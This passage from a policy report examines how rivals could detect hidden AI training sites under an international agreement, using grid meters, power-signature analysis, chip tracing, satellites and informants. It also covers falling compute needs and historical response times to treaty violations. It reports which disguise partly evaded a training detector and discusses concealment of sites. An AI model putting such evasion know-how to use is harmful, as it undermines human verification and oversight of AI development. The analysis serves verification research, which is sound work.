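| 10²⁵ | 24,112 | 329 | 39,966 |
| 10²⁶ | 2,649 | 329 | 6,748 |
| 10²⁷ | 267 | 77 | 804 |

The largest run is the easiest to catch because it needs the most sites. The American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, and only the smallest run could require more inspections than that. A 95 per cent chance of finding a site may still not deter a state that expects a large gain. Under Parshall's rule, a rational cheat goes ahead if the chance of being caught is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). If success is worth 19 times the penalty, a 95 per cent chance is only just enough to deter cheating.

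The calculation leaves out sites that generate their own electricity, and it assumes that every inspector who visits a hidden site recognises it. If inspectors missed half the sites they visited, they would need about twice as many visits. It also assumes American buildings and trustworthy meters. The assumption about meters is the hardest to carry over to a mutual exposure agreement, where the suspected state runs the grid and may control the records. Parshall's results are good evidence of what a government could find at home. A rival could do as well only if it had its own meters on the network and the right to visit suspicious customers at short notice.

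### A power meter on a declared site

Rivals might get that kind of access more easily at declared data centres, whose locations inspectors already know. There, inspectors need to find out whether the owner is using permitted chips for something forbidden. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows how a meter on the site's supply cable could help.

In ordinary training, the chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second. They use more power while computing than while communicating, which gives the whole site's power use a regular rhythm. A site that answers requests from many users has no such rhythm, because the work keeps changing. The rhythm of real training also varies in speed, as when one faulty chip holds up the others, so the researchers use a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency drifts.

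With five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of permitted activity. The meter only has to take two readings a second. The researchers tried eight ways of disguising a run, and only one evaded the method. At its strongest, that disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute samples, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 per cent of those runs. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the computing power needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 per cent.

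These results come from simulated power readings, and readings from a real data centre may be messier. Other machinery with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent every five minutes would mean about three false alarms a day at each site. For the full-day test, Kimpson and his colleagues used a rate of 0.1 per cent. If inspectors ran that test once a day at 100 sites, they would investigate a false alarm about every ten days, which seems manageable.

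The meter detects training but can't distinguish a forbidden run from a permitted one. It would work best at sites whose owners have promised to run only finished models. At a licensed training site, inspectors would still need a way to check what the owner was training.

### Counting the chips

A rival can also trace chips from the factories that make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

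Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in their count, or 78 per cent, to an owner. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at about a quarter of the world total.

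Knowing who bought a chip is much less useful than knowing where it is. Epoch AI's search covered only large, visible sites and had matched just 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips to particular buildings. A government that could demand sales and delivery records would surely do better. Even so, Plan A's estimate that investigators would locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips is far above what anyone has achieved publicly. Astral Codex Ten justifies the estimate on the grounds that most chips sit in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and that customer records should lead to the others. Both reasons are plausible, but the estimate depends on two rival governments opening those records to each other.

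If the world has 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, as in the scenario, the remaining 1.5 per cent that investigators would fail to locate comes to 3 million. Running them all at the example cluster's rate of power use would take 3 gigawatts, or thirty sites of 100 megawatts. Missing chips matter only if someone can run them, so heat and power are a useful check on the chip count.

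Plan A also estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2029. The scenario's secret project, with 500,000, is towards the lower end. These figures count what China could take without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, so American analysts might well have suspicions. The range also doesn't allow for discovery after the deal begins. By 2040 in the scenario, lie detectors, better ways to verify how AI is used and other improved technology have made Plan A's team very confident that no secret project exists. Without that technology, the team is less sure, but still thinks it very likely that someone would detect a project the size of the scenario's.

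Investigators have been slow to find diverted chips. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* recounts that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, in violation of American export controls. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so this was enough for about a million chips. By the time the American government found out, Huawei had a large stockpile. The dies even came from TSMC, the factory that anyone tracking AI chips would watch most closely. An agreement that put inspectors inside the factory should detect diversion better than export controls, but inspectors would have only the old records for chips sold before it took effect.

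### People who know

A person who has worked at a hidden site can tell the rival where it is, which saves the rival from searching a whole country. The UN recommends whistleblower protection as one way to check what AI developers tell inspectors. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues more broadly that AI will make technical spying cheap and fill the world with false information, making trusted human sources more valuable.

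Nobody has measured how quickly such a source would appear. In the earlier example of 500 people, a 39 per cent chance of discovery in a year is equivalent to about 4 per cent a month. Smaller sites employ fewer people, so human sources, like satellites and grid records, are less likely to reveal them. The most important sources may not work at the site. An accountant who saw the chip order, or an engineer who helped plan the power supply, could expose the project before it began.

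### From detectable to detected

Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow shows that a visible site can go at least three years without public exposure. Commercial satellite images showed construction there in 2006, but the IAEA did not learn about the plant until Iran disclosed it in September 2009. American officials then said that they had been watching the site for several years and had waited to disclose it until they were confident of its purpose.

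Even if satellites can detect a 100-megawatt site, how long detection takes depends on the chance that somebody looks at the right place and recognises the site in a given week. If that chance is a constant *p*, the probability of detection within *n* weeks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. No one has published a value for *p*, so the table uses guesses of 20, 5 and 1 per cent.

Parshall's inspection figures allow a better calculation for sites hidden behind a larger customer's meter. His results imply that a site with 2,048 H100s has about 690 possible hosts. The table assumes that inspectors make 25 random visits a month among hosts of the right size and always recognise a hidden site when they visit it.

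| Case | By month 1 | By month 3 | By month 6 | By month 12 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-megawatt site, little concealment (20% a week) | 62% | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Guess |
| 100-megawatt site, serious concealment (5% a week) | 20% | 49% | 74% | 93% | Guess |
| 10-megawatt site, serious concealment (1% a week) | 4% | 12% | 23% | 41% | Guess |
| 49 sites of 2,048 H100s | 85% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Modelled |
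| 1,313 sites of 16 H100s | 13% | 34% | 57% | 81% | Modelled |
| One site of 2,048 H100s | 4% | 11% | 22% | 43% | Modelled |

The fourth row shows the example cluster of 100,000 H100s divided among 49 sites. Each site is too small for satellites to find reliably, yet about 40 random visits would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Dispersal makes each site harder to find but increases the chance that inspectors find one of them. Finding one would give them evidence of a violation, but they might still not know where the other 48 were.

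All six rows are probably optimistic. The first three assume that each week's images give an independent chance to find the site, but a building that looked like a warehouse in March will probably look like one in April. Some well-hidden sites might never be found this way, however long the rival watched. The last three rows assume that the inspectors have already guessed what size of site to look for. If they had to divide their visits between large and small hosts, each kind of site would take longer to find. Those three rows also apply only with access to the other country's grid.

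The percentages are also for a first identification, whereas this report measures detection time up to the point when the rival has evidence it is willing to act on. If the rival had the right to inspect any suspicious building at short notice, confirmation might take a few days. Without that right, analysts might have to wait for more images or a human source. One to three months seems a reasonable guess for a large site, though Fordow suggests it could take much longer.

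A new underground site gives the rival the most time to look. Excavation and fitting out take 11 to 17 months, and roads, rubble and new power lines are visible well before any chips run. With a 5 per cent chance of detecting the work each week, a rival would probably find it within three or four months, but there is about a one-in-fourteen chance that it would still not have found it after a year. A converted mine takes only 5 to 8 months to prepare and needs less visible work outside, so the rival would have less time to look and a lower chance of detection each week.

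The rival could detect some violations at declared sites much sooner. If crews remove ten racks a day from a 100-megawatt site, its power use drops by 1.35 megawatts a day, or more than 1 per cent. At two racks a day, the drop takes nearly four days to reach 1 per cent, and at a one-gigawatt site it takes 37 days. Normal changes in the workload could easily hide a 1 per cent drop, so inspectors would do better to count the racks. A complete count every week would reveal missing racks within seven days, however slowly crews removed them.

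If a site is only supposed to run models, the meter tested by Kimpson and colleagues could detect forbidden training in about a day, while a rival relying on monthly visits could take up to a month. Power meters, satellites and chip counts would all miss the copying of model weights, because it produces no noticeable heat and moves no chips.

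## Falling compute needs and the size of a hidden site

A detection limit of about 10 megawatts protects an agreement only while a dangerous AI project needs more power than that. The power needed keeps falling because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. In a few years, a project that needs the 100-megawatt example cluster today might fit in a building that satellites miss.

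### How fast a site could shrink

Algorithmic efficiency describes how much computing it takes to reach a given level of performance. It improves when developers find better training methods or better data. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares the effect to owning a larger fleet of chips. If the computing needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the number of chips needed after *t* years is

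N(t) = N₀ / gᵗ,

where N₀ is the number needed today and the training takes equally long in both cases. The site falls to a detection threshold after

t = ln(N₀ / N_threshold) / ln g years.

At a threefold yearly gain, the compute needed would fall from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 10,000, about what 10 megawatts can run, in ln 10 ÷ ln 3 = 2.30 ÷ 1.10 = 2.1 years. At a 1.5-fold gain, which Rahman assumes for a treaty that restricts AI research, the same fall would take 2.30 ÷ 0.405 = 5.7 years.

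A smaller site also makes the move quicker. The state would have 55 racks to install instead of 550, so at ten racks a day the move would take about 16 days instead of 65. Under the earlier guesses for a well-concealed site, the rival's chance of finding it within a year would drop from 93 per cent to 41 per cent.

The number of chips the state needs to run the finished model is also falling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an estimate, based on the prices of openly available models, that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model at a given level of performance about threefold each year. At that rate, a million AI workers, which need about 70,000 H100-equivalents today, would need 10,000 in 1.8 years.

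### Chips that use less power

Satellites and power meters can reveal a site's power use, so more efficient chips make the site harder to detect even if training methods stay the same. Parshall gives ratings of 1.28 kilowatts per chip for an H100 server and 0.66 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for the GB200 NVL4, a newer liquid-cooled server. For both, the table uses his assumptions that servers run at 80 per cent of their rating and that cooling adds 60 per cent.

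| Chips at the site | Power for 100,000 H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents on 10 MW | Years to reach 10 MW at a threefold gain | At a 1.5-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 163 MW | 6,100 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Example cluster | 100 MW | 10,000 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| GB200 NVL4 | 85 MW | 11,800 | 1.9 | 5.3 |

If chips keep improving, their gains multiply those from better methods. The two servers' ratings suggest that power per unit of computing falls roughly 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a threefold gain from methods, that would bring the example cluster down to 10 megawatts in 1.7 years.

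But a hidden project benefits only if it can get the new chips, which are the ones an agreement can track best. A project that relies on old H100s would stay in the first row.

### How researchers measure the gain

The earliest measurements came from image recognition, where the computing needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects two later results. A 2022 study of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, found that the computing needed for a given score halved every 9 months. A 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023 found a halving every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The 2024 study is the source of the widely used threefold figure, which covers only pretraining.

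Estimates for recent models are higher. The most direct method is to choose a capability level, find the model that reached it with the least training compute by each date, and measure how fast that amount falls. Aaron Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, did this with models from 2023 to 2025, using their average scores on ten tests. The median across capability levels was a 16-fold fall a year, and his weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Taking other studies into account, Scher estimates a 20-fold fall, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200. For example, a Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba outperformed a larger Qwen2.5 model released seven and a half months earlier, using about a tenth of the training compute.

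The method is fragile because each trend line is based on only a few models. In Scher's data, the yearly gain was 30,000-fold at one capability level and twofold at the next. Rohin Shah objected in the comments that the result was due to two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah withdrew that objection but still thinks the method overstates progress, because developers increasingly tune models to the tests and newer models use more compute when they answer.

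Other researchers fit one equation to many models, relating capability to training compute and release date. A 2025 study using this method found a sixfold yearly gain, but it relied on only 12 Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute. The 2024 language-model study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly untrue. Correcting for that could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine, according to a critique that Anson Ho, the study's lead author, discusses in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho's best guess for the current rate, including the later stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2- to 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

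The table shows what these rates would mean for a hidden site. The last column starts from the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Colossus 2 had in June 2026.

| Yearly gain | Basis | Years from 100,000 to 10,000 | Years from 1.1 million to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Assumed under research limits | 5.7 | 11.6 |
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's range | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| 3-fold | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
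| 6-fold | 2025 statistical study | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 20-fold | Scher's estimate | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The threefold rate is therefore probably too slow for planning. If Ho is right, a capability that needs the example cluster today will need a tenth of that cluster a year from now.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some evidence suggests that small projects gain less than these averages. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Together, those inventions improved training efficiency less than 10-fold. When they added published estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total was still under 100-fold, whereas the 2024 study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

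Their explanation is that a few inventions improve efficiency more in larger training runs. The most important was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. It was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of about 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The total gain from all the inventions, extrapolated to the size of 2023's models, is 3,360-fold. The transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

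The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and Ho points out that applying the result to the largest models means extrapolating about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and his co-authors also didn't test improvements in data, which may matter more than new designs. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared training recipes and datasets from 2019 with newer ones and found that better data accounted for most of the improvement, though its models were also small. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are held fixed.

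If gains do depend on scale, the formula above makes the rival's position look worse than it is. Each new method would apply to a training run that earlier methods had already made smaller, so it would cut compute by a smaller factor than the last. If the yearly gain slid from threefold for a 100,000-chip project to twofold for a 10,000-chip one, the fall from 100,000 chips to 10,000 would take 2.6 years, compared with 2.1 at a constant threefold gain. These rates are invented, but they suggest a delay of months.

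A 10,000-chip site is also not small by the standards of these experiments. On Parshall's assumptions, 10,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in two years, roughly what Grok 4's training took, so most gains that worked for Grok 4 should work there too. If much of the progress comes from data, a hidden site can copy the best datasets.

Scale probably matters more for making discoveries than for using them. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, some methods that help at large scale have little benefit, or even do harm, in small tests. A secret laboratory with few chips might therefore reject a useful method that a laboratory with a million chips could test at large scale. The secret laboratory would have to get many of its improvements from other people.

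### A fixed danger or a moving frontier

How much a rival should worry as the necessary site shrinks depends on what the site is for. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, focuses on models that can cause catastrophic harm directly or help build other models that can. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous even if a better model exists elsewhere. On this view, the required capability is fixed and the computing needed to reach it falls every year, so a hidden site will eventually be large enough.

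If the state wants to overpower its rival, it has to match or beat the rival's own AI, and that target moves. When both sides use the same methods, efficiency gains cancel out. What remains is the ratio of their computing power:

hidden share = N_hidden / (N_open × kᵗ),

where *k* is the yearly growth of computing power at the open sites. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If *k* is 3, a hidden site that starts with a tenth of its competitor's computing power has about a ninetieth after two years. It can train a much better model than it could at the start, yet it is further behind. This is the reasoning behind Plan A's claim that small secret projects would take years to become decisive.

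Measured compute needs also fall faster for catching up with an existing model than for pushing the frontier forward. Scher distinguishes the two, and his 20-fold figure applies only to catching up. One reason catching up is faster is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute. A state that has smuggled out a copy of its best model can distil from it. But distillation helps far less if the state wants to overtake everyone else, because it needs a stronger model to copy from.

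The views agree in two situations. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, states would stop training larger models, so the frontier would not advance. A hidden site that could match today's best models would then have caught up with everyone. A hidden site could also catch up if a mutual exposure agreement collapsed and each side destroyed the other's large sites. A site with a ninetieth of the old frontier's computing power might then be one of the largest left.

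AI that can do AI research also blurs the distinction. Automating research takes a fixed level of capability, but a project that reached it could start improving its methods faster than its competitors. Barnett worries about such models because running them could drive progress without another large training run. Gundlach and his co-authors' results suggest one limit on that progress, because a small site would still lack the chips to test ideas at scale. Ho also expects a shortage of compute to slow such a project, though he doesn't rule out a rapid acceleration.

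The moving frontier seems the better guide for an agreement between two powers that mainly fear domination by each other, as long as the exposed sites keep running and growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), for example, assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months. The fixed view is safer for weapons that a weaker party could use, and for any agreement that stops the frontier from advancing.

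### Papers, leaks and limits on research

A hidden project can get part of the yearly efficiency gain from other developers' work. Every published method and good public dataset reduces the number of chips it needs. Even the news that a model has reached some capability helps a little, because other developers then know the goal is possible. Plan A's requirement to publish new algorithms would therefore also help any project hidden beneath a dam.

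A leak can cut a site's computing needs suddenly. If a stolen method cuts them by a factor of *m*, the site falls below the detection threshold ln *m* / ln *g* years sooner. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut computing needs 7.2-fold. At a threefold yearly gain (*g* = 3), such a leak would save 1.8 years, so the example site would fall below the threshold in under four months instead of 2.1 years. Inspectors might have no warning of a leak, whereas steady progress would give them time to adjust.

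Governments could slow the gain by restricting research. The draft treaty would ban work that makes general AI more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify. The proposal estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, so officials could interview many of them and might notice if some disappeared into a secret programme. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research.

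Nobody knows how well this would work. The treaty aims to stop progress entirely, but Rahman thought a partial slowdown was more realistic and assumed his 1.5-fold figure after corresponding with the treaty's authors. Koopmanschap and Barten say the effect of research bans still needs study. Barnett notes that a state might refuse to open its classified research programmes even if they contained nothing forbidden, and that watching human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research. Gundlach and his co-authors suggest that limits on computing might themselves slow discovery, since researchers would have fewer chances to try methods at scale.

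Slower research also has a cost for the rival, because a hidden project can train for longer before a later run overtakes it. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth attempting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware price-performance, software efficiency and investment. With today's yearly growth factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5, the limit is about 4.5 months. If growth slows to 6, 50 and 3 per cent a year, the limit rises to 740 days.

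A training run that lasts 5.4 times as long needs 5.4 times fewer chips for the same amount of computing. About 18,500 H100-equivalents running for two years can therefore do as much as 100,000 running for 4.5 months. If efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year, the number needed for the two-year run falls below 10,000 in 1.5 years, compared with 5.7 years for the shorter run. But the state would then have to hide the site for two years of training, giving satellites, inspectors and informants more time to find it.

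### A threshold written into a treaty

Any fixed limit on computing becomes looser as methods improve. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a set size, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If efficiency triples each year, the gap between the lowest and highest limits equals 6.3 years of progress. A treaty that fixed the limit at 10²⁷ would, after 6.3 years, allow models as capable as those that needed 10³⁰ operations when it was signed.

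Scher and colleagues note that the cluster size at which monitoring is required would also need to fall to a third of its previous level each year to keep the same protection. After two and a half years, a single H100 could do as much as the 16 that their draft treaty leaves unregistered could do at the start. If this trend continued, the treaty would eventually have to cover home computers, which they consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. Barnett thinks controlling AI through computing power would probably fail once a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

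Negotiators could write a yearly reduction in the limit into the text, but they would have to choose a rate. Across Ho's range of 2 to 50, the right limit after two years could be anywhere from a quarter to one 2,500th of the original. A limit that fell too slowly would permit dangerous projects, and one that fell too fast would soon ban ordinary computing. A joint technical body could instead test each year how much computing a given capability takes and adjust the limit. It would need to know the laboratories' best unpublished methods, or its figures would be out of date from the start.

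Lowering the legal limit also does not help inspectors find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail before the other parts of an agreement, because tracking new chips and watching declared sites depend much less on how large a dangerous project has to be. Chips missed in the first count would then matter more each year. If compute needs fell tenfold each year, 10,000 missing H100-equivalents could do in two years what takes a million today.

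## From evidence to action: how long a response takes

Finding a hidden site doesn't shut it down. Fred Iklé, a political scientist who later ran the American arms control agency, made this point in a January 1961 article, "After Detection—What?". Arms control experts were then arguing mostly about how to catch a country that broke a ban on nuclear tests, and Iklé thought they had neglected what would happen next. He wrote that even very good inspectors won't deter a government "if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*).

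Iklé had sorted the possible reactions into four kinds a year earlier, in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960): world opinion, the injured country's political response, military steps to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and punitive steps that go further. He expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He also thought purely restorative steps were a weak deterrent, because a country that cheats gains if it gets away with it and is otherwise no worse off than before the agreement. Iklé summed this up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive steps deter better, but they leave the injured country with higher defence spending and a more dangerous rivalry.

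MACD fits this scheme awkwardly. Destroying the new data centres roughly restores the old military balance. It also wipes out years of investment, so the cheat loses something, but the country enforcing the deal expects to lose its own new data centres too.

### Ten days in October 1962

Once a rival has a suspicious photograph, its analysts must confirm what the photograph shows, its leaders must decide what to do and consult their allies, and its forces must prepare and act. Response time covers every step after confirmation.

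In the Cuban missile crisis, the American government did all of this quickly. A U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. Analysts recognised them the next day, and President Kennedy saw the pictures on the 16th. He and his advisers then argued in secret for most of a week. The air force could not promise to destroy more than about 90 per cent of the known missiles, and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, called an air strike a "Pearl Harbor in reverse", according to Commentary's *The Missiles of October*. The group settled on a naval blockade, which the president announced on the 22nd. The Organization of American States backed it unanimously the next day, and it took effect on the 24th, ten days after the photographs. Ships and troops had been getting ready during the argument, so preparation added little time.

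But the missiles had begun arriving in mid-September, so detection took about a month. Although the United States then acted fast, the blockade didn't stop Soviet crews from working on the missiles already on the island, and they finished much of the work it was meant to prevent. By 28 October, American intelligence judged that all the medium-range sites were operational. Khrushchev agreed that day to take the missiles home, in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

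### Why other responses took months or years

| Case | First strong evidence | Decision | Effect | Evidence to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles in Cuba | 14 October 1962 | 20–22 October | Blockade on 24 October, Soviet promise to withdraw on 28 October | 10–14 days |
| Syrian reactor | March 2007 | Early September 2007 | Israeli air strike on 6 September | About 6 months |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Summer 1983 | Formal finding of a violation in February 1985 | Soviet promise to dismantle it in September 1989 | About 6 years |
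| Russian missile banned by the INF treaty | Late 2011 | Formal finding in July 2014, decision to leave the treaty in October 2018 | American withdrawal in August 2019 | Nearly 8 years |

These are recorded dates, though the starting points are less certain than the endings because governments seldom publish their first suspicions.

In March 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs taken inside a reactor that Syria was building in its eastern desert. American analysts had already noticed the building but could not tell what it was for. Israel asked the United States to bomb it. President Bush refused in July because his intelligence agencies were sure it was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel then attacked alone. It had to act before the reactor started running, because bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material. The two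 governments had taken months to establish that they disagreed about whether the evidence justified an attack.

The Krasnoyarsk radar was a huge early-warning station in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because one in the interior could help run a nationwide missile defence. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, report that American agencies agreed from the start that the radar was a violation, so doubts about the evidence don't explain the six years. Soviet negotiators claimed that it was for tracking objects in space, and that nobody could judge its legality until it was switched on. Later the Soviet government offered to stop construction if the United States stopped work on its radars in Greenland and Britain, then to remove the equipment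 but keep the buildings, and finally to turn the site into an international space centre.

The Americans refused every compromise, which eventually worked, but they threatened very little. None of their responses was specific to the radar. In March 1987 President Reagan called compliance with old agreements an "essential prerequisite" for new ones, but nine months later he signed the INF treaty while the radar was still standing. Former Soviet officials say their government had known the site was illegal and had expected Washington to treat it as a technicality.

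The slowest case involved the INF treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its on-site inspections ended in 2001. By late 2011 American officials were worried about a new Russian cruise missile, but they didn't raise it with Moscow until 2013, and then spent years trying to bring Russia back into compliance. NATO declared Russia in violation only in December 2018. Russia kept its missiles, and the United States eventually left the treaty. It was able to test a missile that the treaty would have banned just 16 days later because it had started the permitted research before leaving.

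Deadlines seem to explain most of the difference. Kennedy thought he had perhaps two weeks before the missiles were ready, and Israel thought it had months before the reactor started. The Krasnoyarsk radar was years from working, and the Russian cruise missile added to a threat Europe already faced. The number of parties probably matters too. America's allies doubted that the radar was a serious violation, and Koch and colleagues think they would have wavered if they had been parties to the treaty.

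An AI violation could combine the worst features of these cases. A half-built data centre is as easy to explain away as a half-built radar, and its owner could also argue that nobody can judge it until it runs. Yet the deadline for a response might be as short as Kennedy's. Any government facing a nuclear rival would do well to settle its arguments in six days, as his did. If the evidence leaves room for doubt, a delay of several months is at least as plausible.

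### Four ways to respond to an AI violation

The times in this table start when leaders have made up their minds.

| Response | Time to take effect | Basis | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold daily "continue" messages | Up to 1 day, half a day on average | Calculated | The owner has secretly altered the chips |
| Withhold monthly messages | Up to a month, about 15 days on average | Calculated | The owner uses the remaining weeks to finish |
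| Cyberattack with access already in place | Hours to days | Guess | Engineers repair the damage quickly |
| Cyberattack from nothing | 6 months or more | Inferred from Ukraine, 2015 | It comes too late |
| Strike with forces in position | Hours to 2 days | Inferred from recent wars | Buried or unknown sites survive, or the strike starts a wider war |
| Strike with forces not in position | A week to several weeks | Guess | The owner sees the preparations |
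| Resume one's own AI programme | Days to months | Guess | The cheat keeps its head start |

Withholding messages is fast and reversible. If the alarm is false, the messages resume and the owner has lost a few days of computing. Leaders should be willing to take this step on weaker evidence than they would need for bombing, so it could shorten both the detection time and the debate over whether to act. But it can't stop chips made before the agreement or chips the owner has tampered with.

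Cyberattacks are fast only if the slow work of preparing them has already been done. The hackers who cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015 had entered the utilities' networks more than six months earlier, and engineers restored the supply within about six hours. Each attack also reveals the flaw it used, which the defender can then fix.

Quietly spoiling a training run may not achieve much more. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from a research institute that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, says that developers watch a model's progress closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. A country's AI chips vary in type and belong to several companies, so one piece of malicious software is unlikely to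 reach them all, and operators who notice it can cut the power before it spreads. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, which it admits are a small sample, sabotage had slowed AI projects but never stopped one.

Strikes are quick once forces are in place. An intercontinental missile reaches its target in about half an hour, and the American bombers that attacked Fordow flew for about 18 hours from Missouri. Hitting a substation would probably kill fewer people than hitting the data halls, so leaders would approve it more readily, but it would leave the chips intact and the damage would be easier to repair. Destroying the halls does more lasting damage but carries a much greater risk of retaliation.

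Resuming one's own programme requires no attack, so a nervous government may well prefer it. But if the cheating state started 60 days earlier and both sides then advance at the same rate, the responding state stays 60 days behind. Both countries are also then in the race they signed the agreement to avoid.

### Drones against data centres in the Gulf

Until 2026 there was little evidence of what a military attack does to a large data centre. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers, and that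 it disabled two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region.

The attack came a day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, according to The Stack. A government that is already at war and has its weapons ready can therefore respond in about a day. We can infer little from this about how long a government would need in peacetime to decide that a building in another country violated a treaty.

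The drones damaged the structures and cut the power, and water used to fight the fires ruined more equipment. Drones struck Bahrain again a few weeks later, and the last reported attack was in early April. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (2026) adds that cooling systems failed and that Amazon expected repairs to take several months. On 15 September, more than six months after the first attack, AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirates zones. The Bahrain region was still effectively offline, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

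A few drones can thus put a data centre out of action for half a year. Some of that delay was due less to the damage than to a fragile truce, which made rebuilding risky, and a shortage of chips. A government that badly wanted its AI programme back would take more risks than Amazon and could seize the parts it needed.

Most customers were running again long before the buildings were, because they had restored backups in other regions. A state with saved weights and spare chips could do the same. Outsiders learned of the Gulf outages straight away, when AWS's customers lost service. A secret training site has no customers, so the attacker would need another way to tell whether it had stopped. The strikes may also encourage hardening. Tom's Hardware reports in *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* that the Emirates is now considering underground data centres.

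### How much delay strikes would buy

Three sites are a small part of a national AI programme, but one quantitative model estimates what a full campaign against American or Chinese compute would achieve. It starts with a target, such as the effective computing power needed to train a superintelligent model. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as extra chips. The model projects each country's stock of chips from published forecasts and lists of known clusters, with China's share of the world total falling from about 14 to 9 per cent. It also estimates how quickly that computing power would produce better algorithms. Finally, it removes some of the chips, runs the projection again and measures how much later the country reaches the target.

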